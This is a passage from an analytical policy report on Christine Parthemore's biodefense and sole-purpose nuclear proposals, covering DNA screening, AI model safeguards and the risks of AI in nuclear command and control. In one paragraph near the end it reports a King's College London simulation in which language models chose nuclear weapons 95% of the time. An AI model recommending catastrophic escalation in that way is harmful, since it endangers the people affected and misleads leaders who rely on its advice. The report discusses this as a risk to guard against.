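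Arnold and Mauroni make a stronger point about lost expertise. An official who has never worked on a weapons program, or on defenses against one, will find it hard to tell a plausible AI scenario from one that only sounds impressive. In a January 2026 exercise, the Harvard team asked scientists, security officials and biosecurity specialists for reasonable worst cases involving AI and biotechnology. The team received more than forty, several of which needed no AI.

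### Which of her measures still apply?

Parthemore has not publicly compared her 2021 proposals with safeguards aimed at AI, so the analysis below is this report's, not hers.

Her practical measures hold up well because they don't depend on how the attacker made the pathogen. A sequencing laboratory can find an unfamiliar virus in wastewater whether it came from a bat, a state program or someone using AI. Early warning arguably matters more if AI makes pathogens easier to produce, since officials would be less likely to know in advance who was working on what. Arnold and Mauroni's criticism also applies least to these measures, because they would help in a natural epidemic even if no one ever used AI to make a weapon. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting called such capacity "no-regret" for similar reasons.

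False alarms could undermine this. BioWatch, a US program to detect biological agents in cities, often reacted to harmless natural microbes, and officials came to distrust it. Even if a national network tested 1,000 sites every day and wrongly raised an alarm only once in 10,000 tests, it would produce about 36 false alarms a year, in a country that might go decades without a real attack. Sequencing should do better than older detectors because scientists can read the genome and check what they have found. AI may help sort the results, as Parthemore and Weber expected. The Pentagon's Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which they wanted at the center of their strategy, has since announced a project on AI-driven disease surveillance.

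Fast countermeasures still matter too. AI may shorten the search for a vaccine or drug, but trials and approval would still take a long time. If AI made attacks more frequent, or let an attacker release more than one agent, the same laboratories, trial sites and factories would have to handle several emergencies at once.

AI most weakens the deterrence part of the 2021 argument. Denial depends on the attacker's judgment, and a small group or a lone individual may not weigh American defenses as carefully as a government would. If AI puts a weapon within reach of more such people, good defenses will limit the harm they do but won't discourage many of them. That makes it more important to keep them from getting a weapon.

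The 2021 article is less useful here. It mentions "preventing access to bioweapons-potential materials" as one part of the strategy, and DNA synthesis screening would fit under that. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. This catches a project when a computer design has to become a physical substance, and it works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. Most prominent companies already follow voluntary standards. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want to make screening mandatory, judge sequences by their function, and require checks on people who buy desktop DNA synthesizers.

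The article contains no equivalent of safeguards on AI models, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, limiting who can use it, and testing it before release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would require such tests for the most capable systems, along with monitoring for misuse and reports of incidents. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting considered safeguards necessary but not sufficient, since a determined user can go to another model. They thought it was most practical at present to act outside the model, through measures such as DNA screening.

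The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) combines the two approaches. After a public meeting on AI in June 2026, the commission called for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics, medical countermeasures, methods for tracing an attack to its source, testing and safeguards for AI models, and DNA screening that adapts as the technology changes. Parthemore and Weber had asked for the surveillance, diagnostics and countermeasures five years earlier. The other measures would go well beyond restoring old budgets. Mandatory DNA screening and model testing would require new legal powers over private companies, mostly outside the Pentagon, to which Parthemore and Weber had directed most of their requests.

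## What role does she want for nuclear weapons, and where does AI come in?

Parthemore wants the United States to keep nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack and, if necessary, respond to one, a policy known as "sole purpose." This position is closely tied to her work on biological weapons, because a country that can quickly stop an outbreak has less reason to threaten nuclear retaliation for a biological attack. She has written about nuclear policy for years, but she does not appear to have said anything in public about AI in nuclear command. The clearest comments from CSR on that subject are Mallory Stewart's.

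### The argument for sole purpose

In October 2021, a month after their article on deterrence by denial, Parthemore and Weber wrote in Defense News that the United States should stop using nuclear weapons to deter biological ones. They objected to the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which described nuclear forces as a "hedge" against chemical, biological, cyber and large conventional threats as well as nuclear ones. Joe Biden had endorsed sole purpose as a candidate in 2020, and Parthemore and Weber wanted him to write it into the next review.

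Parthemore and Weber thought the existing policy was risky because nobody may know whether an outbreak is an attack. Nearly two years into the COVID-19 pandemic, American intelligence agencies still couldn't say with high certainty whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory accident, and China, Iran and Russia were accusing the United States of making it. In a war, similar confusion could lead a president to consider nuclear retaliation for a natural epidemic. They also worried that leaders reluctant to retaliate that way might not look hard enough at whether an attack had happened.

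They also doubted that the threat works, since an enemy has to believe a president would carry it out. They pointed out that while the policy was in force, there had been several chemical attacks and many serious cyberattacks, and the State Department had found that North Korea and Russia had offensive biological weapons programs. This is weak evidence, because the chemical attacks were limited in scale, so the nuclear threat probably never covered them, and a country can keep a biological program while being too afraid of retaliation to use it.

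To show that denial is more reliable, they quoted Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, who gave the example of military forces placed directly in an aggressor's path. An enemy can see troops and tanks, but would find it much harder to judge how fast a country could detect a virus and produce a vaccine.

Finally, they claimed that sole purpose would make the nuclear deterrent "even more credible". They didn't explain this at length, but presumably threats nobody believes make the important ones less credible. A biological attacker would still risk conventional retaliation.

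The timing is a problem for their proposal. They accepted that a denial strategy would take time to build, yet they wanted the review then under way to adopt sole purpose. The United States would have given up the nuclear threat some years before it had the defenses meant to replace it.

Parthemore had made part of this case on her own in a 2020 essay for *Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence in the 21st Century*, a collection from the British policy institute Chatham House. She discussed India, whose doctrine left open nuclear retaliation for a major chemical or biological attack. Terrorists could carry out such an attack, and it might be unclear whether a state had sponsored them. She also warned that officials may write a nuclear plan meant only for a catastrophe, and a later leader could apply it to something much smaller. For example, nobody has defined how bad a cyberattack must be to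 count as "strategic". She wanted governments to restore a clear line between nuclear weapons and all others.

### Why the Pentagon kept the threat

Peter Watkins, a former senior official in Britain's Ministry of Defence, argued the other side in the same collection. An enemy that thinks it cares more than NATO does about the outcome of a war might use a biological weapon or a devastating cyberattack to end the war on its own terms, expecting that NATO wouldn't dare to respond with nuclear weapons. Leaving that response open makes such an attack riskier for the enemy. Watkins wanted governments to have many other tools so that they wouldn't have to turn straight to nuclear weapons, but he saw no reason to rule out a nuclear response in advance.

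The Biden administration took a position closer to Watkins's. In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), it rejected both sole purpose and a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It judged the risk of either policy unacceptable because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. North Korea, for instance, could carry out rapid strategic attacks in East Asia without using a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon also argued that American protection lets allies feel secure without building their own nuclear weapons.

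Allies' views mattered a great deal. At an Atlantic Council event about a week after the review came out, Richard Johnson, the Pentagon official who had guided it, described many months of consultations that he called "nuclear speed dating". The moderator, David Sanger, said he had heard from "extremely unhappy allies" who feared that Biden would adopt a sole purpose policy.

Parthemore had already given her main answer in the 2020 essay, where she argued that a policy of responding to non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons may frighten others without deterring them if few people believe the country would do it. The Pentagon partly conceded this, seeing some room to reduce the nuclear role against China and Russia where a nuclear response might not be credible and other options existed. But even a small chance of nuclear retaliation could be enough to discourage an attack.

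Parthemore noted that an attack a large country could absorb can threaten a small country's survival. She meant this to show that governments will disagree about what counts as a strategic attack, but it also supports the allies' case, because it explains why the exposed ones want a broad American threat.

Her argument is strongest on biological weapons, because an outbreak may not be an attack and better defenses could replace some nuclear deterrence. But sole purpose would also end the nuclear threat against a massive conventional invasion, which vaccines and disease surveillance would not stop.

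The final policy made small concessions to her side. The Pentagon called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons and kept sole purpose as a goal. It also dropped hedging against an uncertain future as a formal role. But it kept the nuclear option for a "narrow range" of other attacks with strategic effects. The United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that meet their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the remaining threat applies mainly to nuclear-armed rivals. Johnson said the Pentagon deliberately gave no examples of such attacks because some people thought the examples in the 2018 review lowered the threshold for nuclear use. As a result, an enemy can't tell from the document whether a biological attack would qualify.

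Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, wrote in *Biden's Disappointing Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) that the new policy backed away from Biden's pledge. In a similar debate in Britain, the European Leadership Network's *Resisting the risks of nuclear mission creep* (2023) opposed expanding nuclear deterrence to cover other threats and favored national resilience, which is close to Parthemore's position.

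### Nuclear-armed cruise missiles

Parthemore has also campaigned for years against nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Cruise missiles fly through the atmosphere under power and can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A country under attack can't tell which is coming until the missile detonates, so it might respond to a conventional strike as if it were nuclear. The nuclear versions also tend to have lower yields, which may tempt leaders to think they could use one without starting an all-out nuclear war.

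She and a Dutch researcher set out ways to eliminate nuclear-armed cruise missiles. In *Revive Arms Control and Start with Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missiles*, van der Meer and Parthemore (2016) considered deals between the United States and either China or Russia, and a regional agreement among China, India and Pakistan. They also thought the United States could act alone, since its conventional strength meant it might have the least to lose. They saw verification as one of the hardest problems, because inspectors would have to confirm that a country's remaining cruise missiles were conventional.

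Weber called for a ban in *Nuclear-Armed Cruise Missiles Should be Banned* (2018), and he and Parthemore returned to the subject in *Cruise Control* (2019). In autumn 2021, after North Korea tested a cruise missile with a range of 1,500 kilometers, Parthemore and John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, wrote *North Korea's wake-up call on cruise missile risks* for The Hill. They argued that ballistic missiles are safer in one respect, because everyone can recognize a ballistic missile launch and would immediately treat one by a nuclear-armed state as a nuclear attack.

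That contrast is too sharp. Russia has fired many conventional ballistic missiles at Ukraine, including a type that can carry nuclear warheads, and nobody responded as if they were nuclear. Parthemore and Gower also overstated a real danger when they called miscalculation "inevitable" if a country launches a cruise missile. Their point is much stronger for a war between two nuclear powers, where each side would fear losing its own weapons in a surprise attack.

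American policy first moved toward her position and then away from it. The 2022 review canceled a planned nuclear cruise missile for submarines, though it kept a new air-launched one. By September 2025 the submarine missile was back in development, according to Maurer's *Don't Make a Submarine-Launched Cruise Missile a Priority* (2025). In *The Nuclear Force of Necessity* (2026), Peters and Glickman expect it to arrive in the 2030s.

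### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support leaders' decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems. In a crisis, satellites and radars might indicate a launch, and officers would judge whether it was real. The president would then confer with advisers about options that planners had mostly prepared beforehand. If the president ordered a strike, the communications network would carry the order to the forces. The whole process could take days or only minutes.

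The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight places where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise, based on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists. The last column of the table gives a plausible failure for each of the four that matter most here.

| Part of the process | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Combine and interpret data from many sensors | It mistakes a harmless event for an attack |
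| Decision support | Summarize information and advise leaders | It sounds certain when it is wrong |
| Planning | Draft and check war plans and targets | An error stays hidden until a crisis |
| Communications | Route messages and find new paths when links fail | An order arrives late or goes astray |

The participants considered AI less risky in weapons research than in decision support, where they thought it could be very dangerous. One panelist argued that slowness can be useful because it gives diplomats time to calm a crisis. Military leaders often want speed. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority.

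Parthemore's own view of these uses is unknown. Her 2020 essay and her 2021 articles on nuclear policy don't mention AI.

### Mallory Stewart's view

In July 2025, Stewart, then CSR's executive vice president, gave an interview about AI and nuclear weapons at a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes her on three dangers: an AI that makes nuclear decisions, one that is open to cyberattack, and one that "hallucinates", or produces false information. She thought rejecting AI entirely would also be a problem. She advised reducing the risks as far as possible and then re-evaluating the technology "every single second".

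She was skeptical of the popular comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. Nuclear weapons programs change, she said, but the underlying capacity of the weapons doesn't evolve the way AI does. She also worried that treating AI as an arms race, while moving away from regulation, would worsen its dangers.

Because models change constantly, as she noted, an agency that tests one version and approves it for nuclear warning may learn little about the next. But Stewart didn't say which uses she would allow or forbid. The laureates were more specific, calling for human control over nuclear command, more time for decisions, and a rule that at least two people must take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

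### What "human control" leaves open

The main international statement on the subject is a nonbinding agreement between Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) discusses the agreement. In its 2022 review, the Pentagon had gone further in one respect by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

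Most of the difficulty lies in using AI to inform the decision. Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he considers automated launch a well-understood danger that governments can prohibit fairly easily. He is more worried about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems, whose output may reach nuclear decision-makers without their knowing that AI produced it.

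For example, one model might identify vehicles in satellite images as missile launchers, and another might summarize the finding for an intelligence report that an adviser uses to brief the president. Even with humans in control throughout, the president's decision may be based on the first model's mistake. Errors can also build up along such a chain. If ten steps are each right 99% of the time and fail independently, all ten will be right only about 90% of the time. People under pressure tend to trust machines too much, so they may not catch the error. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning, and the military to study these indirect routes before a crisis.

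Others have reached similar conclusions. NTI (2025) interviewed 32 experts, partly out of concern that a human in the loop may not be enough if AI makes leaders' information unreliable. Kimball (2026) points out in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that governments have no agreed definition of human control and no way to hold one another to it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) expresses less concern about launch decisions. In a simulation study by King's College London, language models turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but the commentary argues that this is a poor guide to reality because no leader would hand over such a decision or blindly follow an AI's advice. It suggests that Biden and Xi could agree so easily because neither had ever considered handing over the decision. This argument is persuasive about the launch order itself,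 but it does much less to answer Shanahan, because a leader who would never ask an AI for advice may still read a report that an AI helped to write.

Some analysts want more AI in this work. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) thinks the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a crisis might escalate, while humans still decide whether to launch. This seems reasonable for peacetime exercises, when analysts have time to challenge the results, but it would be far riskier when there are only minutes to decide.

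AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it isn't used in NC3. Shanahan warns that a country might use AI to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons that are hardest to destroy in a first strike. Their owner might then fear losing them and be tempted to fire first, even with humans in control of the launch.

Kimball lists sole purpose, the policy Parthemore and Weber proposed in 2021, among the steps that would reduce the risk of miscalculation as AI spreads through nuclear operations. Biological weapons show why it might help. If a biological attack can justify nuclear retaliation, an AI system that helps judge whether an outbreak is deliberate also helps inform a nuclear decision. Parthemore and Weber wanted AI to help with disease surveillance, and under a sole-purpose policy a mistake there would give a president no grounds for using nuclear weapons. Parthemore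 has not made this argument, but it may be the best reason to connect her nuclear proposal with AI.
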